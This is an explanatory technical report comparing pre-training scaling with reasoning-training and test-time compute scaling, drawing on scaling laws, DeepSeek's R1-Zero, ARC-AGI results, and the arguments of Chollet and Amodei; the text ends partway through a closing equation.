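# Whether scaling pre-training and scaling test-time reasoning are distinct routes to generalisation

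## What pre-training, reasoning training and test-time compute are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Until 2024, developers improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more human-written text, a stage called pre-training. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model, developers have also trained models to write out long stretches of working before answering, and have let them use more computation on each question. Researchers disagree about how these two kinds of scaling relate. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, argues that pre-training mostly stores and blends patterns, while reasoning lets the same kind of network adapt to tasks it has not met. His main evidence is the score of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1. Others regard the two as one process, or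 think that reasoning training only brings out what the model already learned in pre-training.

### Pre-training and scaling laws

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a transformer: a stack of layers in which each position can draw on the tokens before it, through an operation known as attention. At the top of the stack the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pre-training compares that output with the token that really came next, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix what each layer computes) so that the right token gets a little more probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss,

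$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ stands for the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At a loss of 2 nats the network gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%, taking the geometric average.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might.

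A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the resources spent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and found a power law for each resource, provided that the others were not the bottleneck:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\quad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\quad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

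Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $C$ the compute when it is divided well between the two. The constants with subscripts come from the fit. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

These formulas would let the loss fall to zero, which cannot happen, since nobody can predict human text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted over 400 models to a form with a floor:

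$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so for a given amount of compute there is a best split between size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model (5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the data). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks.

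Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected these constants after reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published figure. They showed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit puts the floor $E$ at about 1.82 nats, with $A \approx 482$ and $\alpha \approx 0.348$ for model size, and $B \approx 2085$ and $\beta \approx 0.366$ for data. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the main results hold despite this.

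Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need a hundred times the compute and have a loss of about 1.89. Returns in loss therefore diminish, though a small change in average loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. The formula is also less reliable outside the range it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models, not theorems, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's formula predicts less well the further one extrapolates in compute.

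A scaling law for loss does not show what the network has learned. The loss is an average over all tokens, so the same drop could come from remembering more facts, writing smoother grammar or carrying digits correctly. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. It was higher than the loss on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, and the two improved together. But those sources are still ordinary human text, so the result does not show how well a network would handle a task with a new rule.

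### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

Developers train a base model further in several stages. Lambert sorts these into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which fits the style of answers to human judgements; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the answers it verifies as correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, introduced the name RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a second network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a checking function.

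The simplest published example of reasoning training is R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained it from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. A fixed template asks for a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags. The model writes 16 attempts at each training question. A rule compares each final answer with the known one, or a compiler runs the code against test cases. Attempts earn reward for correct answers and for using the tags, but not for the reasoning itself.

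Each attempt $i$ then gets an advantage, which measures how it did against the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and that the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, within limits that keep the new model close to the old one. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already produces sometimes. This is relevant to the claim, discussed later, that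 RLVR merely elicits existing abilities, but it does not settle that claim, because what the model sometimes produces changes during training.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step. As training went on, its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often, although it was not rewarded for length. The released R1 model had a longer training process, which started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and also included general tasks, largely because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and switched between languages.

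### What a chain of thought does while the weights stay fixed

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting predates RLVR. In 2022, researchers found that adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question made large models write out intermediate steps and improved their answers. Reinforcement learning made the chains longer and, on tasks with checkable answers, more useful.

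The mechanism is the one that pre-training set up. Given a question $q$, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the input for the next pass:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same at every step and only the input grows. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. To answer immediately, the network must compute 2 from 5 and 4 in one pass through its fixed stack of layers. If it first writes "9", the next pass takes the 9 as input like any other token, and the layers only have to get from 9 to 2. The written text serves as a scratchpad, holding a result that the network would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

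van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a shift of emphasis in the field from learning during training to learning at inference time, when someone queries the model. "Learning" is a loose word for what a chain of thought does, since no weight changes and, unless someone saves the text, nothing carries over to the next question. Test-time training, which does update the weights on the examples of the task at hand, is a different method.

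Each extra token requires one more pass through the network, which Kaplan and colleagues put at roughly $2N$ operations, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Ignoring that term, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes about $1.4\times10^{15}$ operations for a model of Chinchilla's size. Pre-training Chinchilla took about $5.9\times10^{23}$ operations, as many as some 420 million such chains. A service that answers hundreds of millions of questions this way therefore uses an amount of compute comparable to pre-training.

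### What "scaling reasoning" can mean

People use "scaling test-time reasoning" to mean more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought, or more attempts at the same question. Only the last two are test-time compute, because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights and uses all its compute before any user asks a question.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, plots accuracy separately against training compute for reinforcement learning and against time spent thinking. Both plots use a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rises in both. In practice, reasoning training and test-time compute tend to increase together. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's responses to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both response length and accuracy jumped. A base model and the reasoning model made from it therefore usually differ in both their weights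 and the length of their chains of thought, so attributing a difference in accuracy to one requires holding the other constant.

In a long chain of reasoning, later steps can use or correct earlier ones, but separate attempts at a problem are independent, so something outside them has to choose an answer. The simplest method is a majority vote over the final answers, which needs no reasoning training. Course slides from Stanford University (2026) report that voting raised the score of Minerva, a mathematics model that Google built in 2022, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark of competition problems, and that the gains from voting level off before 100 samples. A better selection method can raise accuracy further. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring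 function ranked 1,000 attempts.

Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. No method of selecting among those attempts can do better than this, and a poor one may fall far short of it. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points by selecting 50 submissions per problem from many candidates. Selecting at random would have scored about 156. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 without a selection method, because the competition's grader did the selecting.

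### Memorising, interpolating and applying a rule

The claims about generalisation depend on three more terms. For example, a network could learn the addition table modulo 7, in which counting returns to 0 after 6. The table has 49 sums, from 0 + 0 to 6 + 6. The network trains on 42 of them, and its trainers hold back the other seven, one from each row.

Memorisation is looking up something seen in training. A network that has only memorised gets all 42 training sums right, but it can only guess at the other seven and would get about one right.

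Interpolation is blending similar cases seen in training. The simplest blend takes the sums on either side in the same row and goes halfway between their answers:

| Sum held back | Correct answer | Neighbours seen in training | Halfway between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 1 + 4 | 5 | 4 and 6 | 5 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 5 and 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 + 3 | 0 | 6 and 1 | 3.5 |
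| 5 + 3 | 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| 6 + 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |

Blending gets five of the seven right and fails on the two where the count wraps round. A network that applies the rule (add, then subtract 7 if the result is 7 or more) gets all seven right.

Two networks can get the same score in different ways. A network that memorises the table but ignores the order of the two numbers can answer 4 + 3 from the stored 3 + 4. It also gets five of the seven sums right, and only the two it misses, 2 + 2 and 3 + 3, distinguish it from the network that blends. The line between blending and rule-following also depends on how the network represents the numbers. If it places them on a circle, with 6 next to 0, then halfway between 6 and 1 is 0, halfway between 5 and 0 is 6, and blending gets every sum right. A claim that a network "only interpolates" therefore needs to specify the space in which it interpolates.

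The seven held-back sums are new to the network, but they are the same kind of sum as the rest. A task is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that can be stated, such as a new length, a new combination or a new rule. The sum 2 + 5 + 6 modulo 7 is out-of-distribution because it is longer than anything in the table. Lookup finds no entry for it, and simple blending has no neighbours to blend. A network that has learned the two-number rule still needs some way to apply it twice, such as writing down 0 as the intermediate result of 2 + 5. A sum modulo 5 is harder still when the network is given only a few solved examples and has to work out that the rule has changed. This last case is the closest to what Chollet means by fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar tasks on the spot.

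### Two questions in one

Pre-training and reasoning could be distinct routes to generalisation in two ways. A model that improves through reasoning might do something different in kind from one that improves through more pre-training, rather than the same thing for longer. Reasoning might also let a model solve tasks that no feasible amount of further pre-training would let it solve.

Whether a reasoning model uses a new mechanism is a separate question from whether it can solve new problems. The model still predicts one token at a time with fixed weights, so its mechanism may be nothing new, but reading back its own intermediate results might let it do calculations that a single pass cannot. Alternatively, reinforcement learning might build a real procedure of search and checking into the chain of thought, but the model might still solve only problems that the base model would also have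 solved, given enough attempts.

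## The case that they are two different routes

Chollet thinks reasoning models are new both in how they work and in what they can solve. His argument starts from a definition of intelligence he published in 2019, years before anyone trained a language model to reason at length.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A skill is competence at some known task, such as chess. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, still use this definition, and Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) expresses it as a ratio, roughly

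$$\text{intelligence}=\frac{\text{range of new situations the system can handle}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{past experience}}.$$

The denominator is there because engineers can increase a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet points out that with near-infinite training data, even nearest-neighbour search, which copies the answer from the most similar stored case, could play a video game better than any human. If someone then changed the rules slightly, the engineers would have to start again. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. A test of intelligence therefore has to hold prior knowledge and experience fixed, as far as possible, and use tasks the system's makers could not have anticipated.

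He also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. Local generalisation covers new inputs close to the training data, such as a photograph of a cat in unfamiliar lighting. Broad generalisation covers unexpected situations within one domain; his example is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which he credits to humans, means handling situations unlike any encountered before with little or no new data. He places ordinary deep learning at the local end because it generalises by interpolation.

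### A store of programs, and what it lacks

Chollet has described language models in much the same way for years. In an October 2023 passage collected in the programmer Simon Willison's *10 posts tagged “francois-chollet”*, he compared a model to a database of millions of "vector programs" and a prompt to a search query. A vector program is a small text-processing function that training has encoded in the weights, such as sorting a list in Python or rewriting a passage in a pirate's voice. The database is continuous, so a slightly different prompt leads to a slightly different program, and a prompt can combine a fact and a style that never occurred together in training. On this view, the model can produce text that nobody has written, but only by retrieving or interpolating.

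One of Chollet's examples is a trick question. In the months after ChatGPT came out, users who asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers was heavier were told that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the common version of the riddle (one kilo of each). This is good evidence that the model sometimes retrieved an answer without using the numbers in the question, but weaker evidence that language models only ever retrieve. Chollet adds that companies later patched such prompts one by one.

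According to Chollet, the store lacks a way to recombine its contents. He believes that most new situations are new arrangements of a fairly small number of familiar parts, which he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. An intelligent system must first extract those parts from experience as abstractions, then assemble them into a model of each new situation. Pre-training extracts the parts, though wastefully, but does not assemble them for a new task because the weights are frozen by the time the task arrives. For the sum 2 + 5 + 6 modulo 7, this would mean that a plain language model can fetch the program for adding two numbers but cannot, on its own, write a new program that calls it twice.

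Chollet concedes that the boundary is not sharp, because one can embed a discrete program in a continuous space, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can fit any set of points. He objects on practical grounds that a network needs huge amounts of data to learn such a program and still makes mistakes, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

Chollet argues that reasoning models supply the missing half, the ability to recombine stored functions for a new task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which he wrote for the nonprofit he co-founded to run competitions on his benchmark, treats the chain of thought as a program in natural language. The model recombines its stored functions by writing out steps for the task, and then carries those steps out. He names test-time training and search in the network's internal representations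 as other ways to do the same job. His main distinction is therefore between systems that stay static when given a new task and systems that adapt to it, with long reasoning as one of several ways to adapt.

### What an ARC-AGI-1 task asks

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's attempt to measure intelligence in this sense. In each task, the solver sees at least two, and typically three, pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. It then receives a new input and has two attempts to construct the correct output, cell by cell. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values, which people see as colours and a language model usually receives as digits.

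In 2024, OpenAI's o3 failed a task whose rule, as Willison describes it, is to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn every rectangle the line crosses blue. Solving it takes what psychologists call core knowledge, a sense of objects, inside and outside, and small numbers, most of which children have before the age of four. It requires no language or facts about history or science. Two people who tried the private evaluation tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. Since each task has its own rule, practising on other tasks should help little, and the three or so examples in each task are nearly all the relevant experience a solver gets.

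### What each kind of scaling did to the score

Chollet estimates that developers scaled up their models roughly 50,000-fold from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4.5 in 2025, and the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% to around 10%. He calls these models "base LLMs", a looser use of the term than this report's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* applies the label to any standard language model that answers without extended reasoning, and GPT-4.5 had been fine-tuned for chat.

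A 50,000-fold increase is 4.7 tenfold increases, so the gain was about 2 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 75% would take about thirty more tenfold increases, far beyond what anyone could build. But the rate may well not hold. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 and GPT-4.5 about 10% the year after, so half of the gain came at the very end, and benchmark scores often stay near zero for a long time before they climb.

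In December 2024, ARC Prize tested the version of o3 now known as o3-preview. OpenAI asked for two settings, one with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task and one with 1,024. The results on 100 unpublished tasks were as follows.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |

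The last row is the totals divided by 100 tasks and by the number of samples. Samples were equally long in both runs, so all the extra compute went into generating more of them. Going from 6 to 1,024 samples is 7.4 doublings, and the score rose by 11.8 points, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average.

That is a modest gain. Extending the same line backwards gives a score a little above 70% for one sample. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because the first few repeats often help the most. But it would have to be very much lower to change the conclusion that most of the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3-preview came from o3-preview's training and from what it wrote within a single attempt, rather than from repeated attempts.

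Dollar costs are a poor guide to these runs, and token counts are safer evidence, because OpenAI never released o3-preview and ARC Prize has had to use other models' prices. In December 2024, Willison noted that 400 public tasks at 6 samples cost $6,677, or about $17 per task. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, put the 6-sample setting at $200 per task. Since a revision in December 2025, ARC Prize has given $26 per task for the unpublished tasks.

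ARC Prize's June 2025 comparison also shows what lay between 10% and 75%. A selection:

| Model | Extended reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high), as released | yes | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | 35.7% | $1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 33.0% | $0.57 |
| Grok 3 Mini (low) | yes | 16.5% | $0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 15.8% | $0.06 |
| Grok 3 | no | 5.5% | $0.01 |
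| Llama 4 Maverick | no | 4.4% | $0.01 |

Every reasoning model here beats every model without reasoning. The most telling comparison is between xAI's two models. Grok 3 Mini, the reasoning model, is smaller than Grok 3 but scored three times as high at almost the same cost. This is what one would expect from Chollet's account.

The spread of scores among the reasoning models fits his account less well. In *Deep Learning with Python* he describes ARC-AGI-1 as essentially a binary test: a system without fluid intelligence scores near zero, and one with some scores extremely high. Yet five of the seven models in the table score between 15.8% and 60.8%. In 2024 ARC Prize found that the earliest reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, and took roughly ten times as long. Because scores rise gradually from one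 reasoning model to the next, the ability seems more likely to grow with training than to appear all at once when a model starts reasoning.

### Other explanations of the jump

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on about 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training tasks. This was allowed because Chollet made those tasks public so that systems could learn the format and the core knowledge. But it matters for an argument about efficiency, because the human testers needed no such practice. OpenAI staff said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that they had done no work aimed specifically at the benchmark. ARC Prize reported that it had not tested a version trained without the puzzles, so it could not say how much they had contributed.

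The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 comes closest to such a test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and the June figure at high effort was 60.8%. OpenAI had not trained this model directly on the puzzles, though its web data probably included some of them. But the model also differed in having less test-time compute and extra tuning for chat, so the 15-point gap between 60.8% and 75.7% does not measure the effect of training on ARC. Direct training on the puzzles cannot explain most of the jump, because the released o3 scored about six times as high as GPT-4.5 without it.

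A second explanation is brute force. Chollet reports that enumerating short programs and checking them against the examples could solve up to 50% of ARC-AGI-1 years earlier, and that by the end of 2024 a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could reach 81% on the private tasks. Nobody regards program enumeration as fluid intelligence, so a high score alone does not establish it. Chollet's December 2024 report says that o3's scores are not just the result of brute-force compute, but his textbook says that they felt more like cracking a code with a supercomputer. The token counts support the report's judgement, at least for the 6-sample run. In 56,000 tokens a model can write out and check perhaps dozens of candidate rules, far fewer than an enumerator tries.

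Reasoning may also help more with reading the puzzle than with finding the rule. A text-only model receives a grid as rows of digits, so it has to work out from their positions a shape that a person would see at once. o3-preview was also text-only, so the format alone does not explain the gap between its score and GPT-4.5's. But o3-preview may have used some of its 56,000 tokens to work out what was where in the grid. To the extent that it did, the low scores of plain models are weaker evidence about their ability to handle a new rule than Chollet supposes.

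A cleaner comparison would keep one set of weights and switch the reasoning off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, comes close, though on a later benchmark of small games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% at "none". When ARC Prize let it use OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations, it scored 96.7% even at "none". These scores don't isolate the effect of pre-training, because reinforcement learning had already changed the weights, and the model can still work things out in writing with the reasoning setting off, since it plays over many turns and can keep notes between them. Astra scored higher at "none" than at "low", which suggests that the setting is a poor measure of how much adapting the model does.

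### What "architecture is everything" could mean

In his December 2024 report, Chollet made a stronger claim, that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". He acknowledged that he was guessing at what the architecture was. He supposed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, perhaps somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through board game moves, while a second model scored them. He took the tens of millions of tokens used per task as a sign that this search was following and abandoning an enormous number of paths.

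o3 could have produced the published token counts more simply, by writing many separate chains of thought and then choosing an answer from them. The 57 million tokens per task are 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each, and a model can write 56,000 tokens in a single chain. R1-Zero's limit for a single chain was higher than that, and it used no evaluator or search procedure. A majority vote could have chosen the final answer from o3's samples. OpenAI staff also described o3 as the result of further scaling up the reinforcement learning used for o1. OpenAI has not published how o3 works, so it may still use a guided search, but the evidence that Chollet cited does not require one.

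Whether scaling reasoning leaves the architecture fixed depends on what counts as the architecture. If it is the layout of the network, meaning the layers and the attention between them, then R1-Zero shows that reasoning training can leave it unchanged, and Chollet's sentence is false of o3 if o3 was made the same way. If it is the whole system that turns a question into an answer, then a great deal changed between GPT-4 and o3-preview, because o3-preview reads back tens of thousands of its own tokens and some procedure picks among many attempts. Chollet's sentence is defensible in this second sense, but it then doesn't imply that the network needed a new design.

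Chollet also wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. That is plausible for pre-training compute, given the record of 50,000-fold scaling. But reinforcement learning also uses training compute, and can apply it to the same kind of network. The remaining differences are whether a developer trains the network to predict human text or to produce answers that pass a check, and how much the network is allowed to write before answering. This is compatible with Chollet's main claim, because recombining known functions in a chain of thought would still be recombination even if no evaluator were steering it.

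A month later, R1-Zero contradicted one of his reservations by learning to reason without chains of thought written or labelled by human experts. He had thought that such systems depended on these examples and could not learn to reason by themselves the way AlphaZero had learned to play.

### From fixing the limitation to the limits of knowledge

In February 2024 Chollet wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation". Ten months later he wrote that o3 had fixed the paradigm's fundamental limitation, its inability to recombine knowledge at test time. He was more measured in January 2025, writing that passing ARC-AGI-1 meant a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence" but showed rather little about how intelligent it was.

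In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues write that reasoning models can adapt to tasks at some distance from what they know, as long as the underlying model has a grounding in the broader domain. They conclude that current systems can reliably automate a kind of task when the pre-training data covers the domain well enough and a program or some other check can separate good answers from bad. They rank the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning alongside that of the transformer, but still call for new ideas that would separate reasoning from knowledge.

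When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained arrays of integers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's colour code. It had evidently absorbed a good deal of ARC material in training. Partly from this, Chollet and colleagues infer that developers can now overfit a benchmark without the model ever seeing the test tasks, provided that the public tasks are similar enough to the private ones, though they cannot quantify the effect. They also report, to make a different point, that Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens on an ARC-AGI-1 task that the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. This fits the overfitting explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have searched a large space of programs in 96 tokens and may have recognised the type of puzzle. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had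 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so the benchmark is no longer useful for distinguishing the leading models.

The claim about knowledge coverage is hard to test. The successes that Chollet and colleagues cite, in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, come from fields with both plentiful text and checkable answers, so checkable answers alone could explain them. Separating the two factors would require a domain where answers are easy to check but little human writing exists, and a measure of coverage that doesn't depend on the model's performance. Without such a measure, one could explain any success or failure by assuming that the model had or lacked the relevant knowledge.

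The claim that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way is also open to question. According to the kaleidoscope hypothesis in Chollet's own textbook, nobody, however intelligent, could respond to a situation that shared nothing with their past. On that view, people also depend on prior knowledge, and they differ from reasoning models only in how far beyond it they can go. The two kinds of scaling would not be independent routes either, because pre-training would determine the domains a model can work in, and reasoning would determine how far it can get beyond the familiar parts of them.

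Chollet's most recent first-hand statements support both sides. In March 2026, when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, he said in an interview (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Fast Company Middle East) that current models have more knowledge than a person but a "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time", so they get lost in a game they have never played. He also said that a near-perfect score, if models reached it without brute force and without training on millions of games, would mean they had the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale.

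Six months later, Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing context. In a report that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize says the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and usually needed fewer moves than the median human tester. It calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not general intelligence. These results are difficult to reconcile with a very low ability to recombine, unless OpenAI had trained Astra on a great many similar games, which outsiders cannot check.

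## The case that they are one process

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that reinforcement learning gave developers something new to scale but did not change why scaling works. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said he still holds a 2017 hypothesis he calls the "Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that keeps producing gains as training scales up. Predicting the next token is one such objective, and earning a reward for reaching a goal is another. On this view, Chollet's two routes are the same process with different training objectives.

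### What the scaling curves have in common

Amodei said that reinforcement learning is "actually just the same" as pre-training, in that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training time. He said that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks as well as mathematics contests, but gave no figures.

The best public figures on scaling reinforcement learning come from OpenAI's charts, and Toby Ord read the slopes off them in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). On the o1 chart, accuracy on the AIME competition rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning. On a later chart, which covers o1 and o3 and uses another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more. Both are roughly 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The trend is regular, but the data come from one company and one competition,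 and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on this kind of scaling thin.

The curves also measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues found that pre-training loss falls as a power law in compute, while OpenAI's charts show accuracy rising with the logarithm of compute. Over a short range nobody could tell the two shapes apart. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.79, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute with the same initial slope would give 0.77. Over a long range the shapes must differ, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. Ord takes the straight part of the accuracy curve to be the middle of an S-curve.

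Even a perfect match would not show a shared mechanism. OpenAI's plot of o1's accuracy against time spent thinking is also roughly straight, with about twice the slope of the training line by Ord's reading, but thinking longer involves no training. A program that guesses blindly could produce the same shape. Suppose a tenth of the problems on a test take about ten guesses, another tenth a hundred, another tenth a thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in guesses then adds ten points. A straight line may therefore reflect how the problems vary in difficulty more than the method used to solve them.

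The curves do support Amodei's practical point that developers can put in more compute and expect a gain, but they don't show how long developers can afford to do so. Ord suggests, as an illustration, that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by 5.5.

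### Generalisation from breadth

Amodei bases his argument about generalisation on an analogy with early language models rather than on the curves. He recalled that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and that models of that period that improved on one kind of text did not improve much on others. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad collection of web pages linked from Reddit. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as it expands from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

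GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth. A clean test for reinforcement learning would fix the compute, vary how many kinds of task are used in training, and measure performance on the kinds left out. Amodei reported no such experiment. He said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but his remaining doubt about the next ten years concerns tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

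In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, discusses OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports whose success is hard to measure. He regards it as proof that reasoning models can succeed outside mathematics and code. He is right, but the example doesn't show that the skill spread from checkable tasks, since OpenAI could have trained the model on reports that people or other models had graded.

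### One update rule, two sources of text

The strongest technical argument for continuity is that the two kinds of training change the weights in nearly the same way. Write $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ for the direction in which to move the weights so that a given token becomes more probable. Leaving out refinements such as the limits on how far each update can go, the two updates are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{pre-training}} \propto \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{RL}} \propto A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

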